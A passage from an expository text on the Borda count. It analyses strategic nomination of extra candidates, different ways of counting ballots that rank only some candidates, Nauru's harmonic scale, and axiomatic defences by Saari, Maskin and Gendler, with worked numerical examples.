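In his example, 60 Red voters prefer R1 and 40 Blue voters prefer B1. The Blues then nominate a second candidate, B2, whom everyone likes slightly less than B1. The Reds vote R1, B1, B2 and the Blues vote B1, B2, R1. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, B1 beats R1 by 240 to 220.

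The Reds can respond by adding a second candidate. Each Red voter puts R1 ahead of B1 by as many points as there are Red candidates, and each Blue voter puts B1 ahead of R1 by as many points as there are Blue candidates. Quiggin expected the Blues to answer with a third candidate and the two sides to keep adding candidates indefinitely. On his figures, a third Blue candidate only produces a tie, and the Blues need a fourth to win.

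| Red candidates | Blue candidates | R1 | B1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 160 | 140 | R1 wins |
| 1 | 2 | 220 | 240 | B1 wins |
| 2 | 2 | 320 | 280 | R1 wins |
| 2 | 3 | 380 | 380 | Tie |
| 2 | 4 | 440 | 480 | B1 wins |

The Reds could instead vote strategically, with half ranking B1 second and half B2. If the Blues all put B1 first, R1 then wins by 220 to 210. This defence works only if the Reds have more than four-sevenths (about 57%) of the votes. With 54 Reds and 46 Blues, B1 wins by 219 to 208.

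If the Reds have only one candidate and don't respond, the Blues can win with any share above 1/m. This is the limit Borda calculated in 1784. Nurmi, in *Assessing Borda's Rule and Its Modifications*, counts it in the rule's favour because it protects minorities. With four options, a majority of up to three-quarters can't dictate the result just by agreeing on a first choice. Anyone who values this protection has to accept that a minority can strengthen it by nominating more candidates.

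The philosopher Michael Dummett was less alarmed than Quiggin. In *The Borda count and agenda manipulation* (1998), he accepted that adding an option that everyone ranks just below option y can make y win, but he thought strategic use of this effect "not greatly to be feared". He still considered the effect evidence of a defect in how the rule measures distance on a voter's scale of preference.

Which of them is right depends on who draws up the list of candidates. Under the Borda count, a party in a public election has good reason to nominate a second and third candidate, who would split its vote under plurality. A rule of one candidate per party is easy to evade. Brian Weatherson, commenting on Quiggin's article, recalled that Dummett had suggested such a rule, but objected that people could set up several parties with the same ideals.

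A closed list works better when someone with no stake in the result draws it up. It prevents late additions, and a short one also limits burying. Cutting ten candidates to three reduces the largest swing from 8 points to 1, so one voter can gain only if there is a tie. But Quiggin pointed out that restricting the candidates amounts to a first round of voting. If the electors vote on the shortlist, they can manipulate that vote instead, as Kiribati's parliament did when it chose the candidates for president.

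### Ballots that leave candidates out

Few voters can rank a long list completely. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, compare three ways to count a ballot that ranks only some of the candidates:

- The untreated count gives the listed candidates their usual points and the others nothing.
- The averaged count, which Dummett introduced, shares the remaining points equally among the unlisted candidates.
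- The modified Borda count gives 1 point to the last candidate listed, 2 to the one above, and so on, so a ballot with one name is worth a single point.

Suppose there are five candidates and a voter's true order is ABCDE. A complete ballot gives 5 points to the first choice, 4 to the second, and so on down to 1. The table shows A's lead over B, in points, on each ballot.

| Method | Complete sincere ballot | Only A listed | Complete ballot with B last |
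|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Averaged | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Modified | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Under the unmodified count, listing only the favourite hurts B more than burying does, and the voter doesn't have to give points to anyone else. If everybody does it, the election becomes a plurality vote. The modified count removes the reward for a short ballot but leaves burying as effective as before, because a voter who ranks every candidate and puts B last still gives the favourite the full 4-point lead over B.

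Fox and Bruyns applied these methods to the ballots from 421 American elections held between 2004 and 2023. They looked for elections in which some group of voters could have elected a candidate they preferred to the winner, either by listing fewer names or by moving that candidate to the top.

| Method | Listing fewer names would work | Compromising would work |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 46.6% | 10.0% |
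| Averaged | 22.3% | 13.8% |
| Modified | Never | 20.4% |

The study suggests that compromising works more often under the modified count because that count awards fewer points in total, which makes the margins smaller. The groups of voters could be of any size, and some would have been very hard to organise. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election, 950 of 1,589 voters would have had to make the same switch. The study didn't test burying on complete ballots, the main weakness of the modified count.

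The untreated and modified counts also give some voters less weight than others. In a 2018 two-candidate election in San Leandro, California, 11,902 voters put Aguilar first and 11,358 put Thomas first. Thomas would have won the untreated count by 30,286 points to 30,226, because more of Aguilar's supporters than Thomas's also listed the other candidate.

Nurmi gives an example of the opposite problem under the modified count. Four of nine voters rank all seven candidates, with A first and B second. The other five like A least, but each lists only a favourite, and three of them name B. A wins with 28 points to B's 27, although a majority would prefer any other candidate. Voters who know this have a reason to fill in the lower places, even with candidates they have no opinion about.

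The averaged count avoids this problem by giving every ballot the same total. It still rewards short ballots somewhat, but that seems a smaller fault than ignoring part of the electorate.

Nurmi also describes the quota Borda system, which elects any candidate with a large enough share of first places before points are considered. For a single seat, the quota is half the voters, so a candidate whom more than half rank first wins even if other voters bury them. A would therefore have won in the 21-elector example based on Daunou's report. But any rule that always elects a majority's first choice has a leverage of at least (n − 1)/2 when n is odd, so adding the quota removes the Borda count's main advantage on that measure.

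### Nauru's scale

Nauru gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on down to 1/m for last place among m candidates. This makes the gap between first and second much larger than the others. The table shows the swing with six candidates, as a share of the points gap between first and last place.

| What the voter wants | Borda count | Nauru's scale | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
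| 1st choice to beat 2nd | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| 2nd choice to beat 3rd | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 5th choice to beat 6th | 80% | 96% | 100% |

Nauru's scale halves what a voter can gain by burying her second choice to help her favourite, but it gives her more power to choose between candidates she ranks low. A sincere ballot puts her fifth choice ahead of her sixth by only 1/30 of a point, while a false one can widen the gap to 5/6. One false ballot can therefore count as much as 25 sincere ones, compared with five under the Borda count.

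Fox and Bruyns left Nauru's scale out of their tests because its steps are irregular, but they tested a similar one in which each place earns twice the points of the place below it. As expected from the swings, listing fewer names would have worked less often than under the averaged Borda count (12.1% of elections compared with 22.3%), while compromising would have worked more often (17.6% compared with 13.8%).

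Nauru's scale limits the effect of extra candidates much better than the Borda count does. In Quiggin's example, R1 would still beat B1 by about 73 points to 70 after B2 entered. A third Blue candidate would produce a tie, and a fourth would let B1 win. But each Red voter always gives R1 half a point more than B1, and a Blue voter can never give B1 a lead of more than 1 point over R1, however many candidates enter. A minority of less than a third therefore can't win this way, whereas under the Borda count any minority can if it nominates enough candidates. For a public election with open nominations, this is a strong reason to prefer Nauru's scale.

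### Why some theorists still want equal steps

Saari's main argument for the Borda count is that certain groups of ballots cancel out and should not affect the result, which has nothing to do with strategy. One such group is a ranking and its reverse, such as ABC and CBA. Another is a cycle such as ACB, BAC and CBA, in which each candidate is first once, second once and last once. According to Nurmi, only the Borda count leaves the winner unchanged when either kind of group is added to the ballots.

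Nurmi illustrates this with five voters who rank the candidates ABC and three who rank them BCA. B wins the Borda count by 11 points to A's 10, but A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 5 votes to 3. When nine voters are added, three with each ranking in the cycle, every candidate gains 9 points, so B still leads by one. But six of the new voters prefer B to A and only three prefer A to B, so B now beats A by 9 votes to 8 and becomes the Condorcet winner.

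Saari takes this to show that voters who favour nobody can affect one-to-one contests. Nurmi names the philosopher Mathias Risse as a recent critic on the other side. Someone who cares about one-to-one contests can reply that the nine newcomers do favour somebody, since they prefer B to A by two to one. Their votes cancel out only if we compare the places each candidate occupies, which is already the Borda count's method. Saari's argument therefore can't settle the matter for people who start from majorities, although the reply doesn't refute the Borda count.

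Arrow required the collective order of two candidates to depend only on which of the two each voter prefers. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls this condition too strict because it prevents a rule from reflecting how strongly voters feel. Suppose 55% of voters rank three candidates YXZ and 45% rank them XYZ. With 3, 2 and 1 points, Y beats X by 255 to 245 per 100 voters. If the 45% instead rank them XZY, X beats Y by 245 to 210. Maskin defends the change of winner because a voter who ranks Z between X and Y probably has a stronger preference between the two.

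Maskin therefore also allows the result between two candidates to depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. He proves in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this weaker condition and several others that nearly all voting rules satisfy.

*Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2025) uses even fewer assumptions. It shows that, with at least four candidates and a finite number of voters, only three rules satisfy Maskin's weaker condition and treat all voters equally and all candidates equally: the Borda count, the Borda count in reverse, and a rule that always declares a tie. Of these, only the Borda count ensures that a candidate whom everyone prefers to another finishes higher. Gendler had earlier found quite different rules that also qualify when there are three candidates.

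These theorems are a strong argument for anyone who accepts that the places between two candidates should count. Daunou would have rejected that premise, and so would a defender of one-to-one majorities. The theorems also compare only elections with the same candidates, so they don't cover manipulation by a party that adds new ones.

They also do not answer the objection about false ballots, which Maskin's own example illustrates. If the 45% truly rank the candidates XYZ, they can vote XZY and turn a ten-point defeat into a 35-point victory. Their false ballots would count as evidence of a strong preference.
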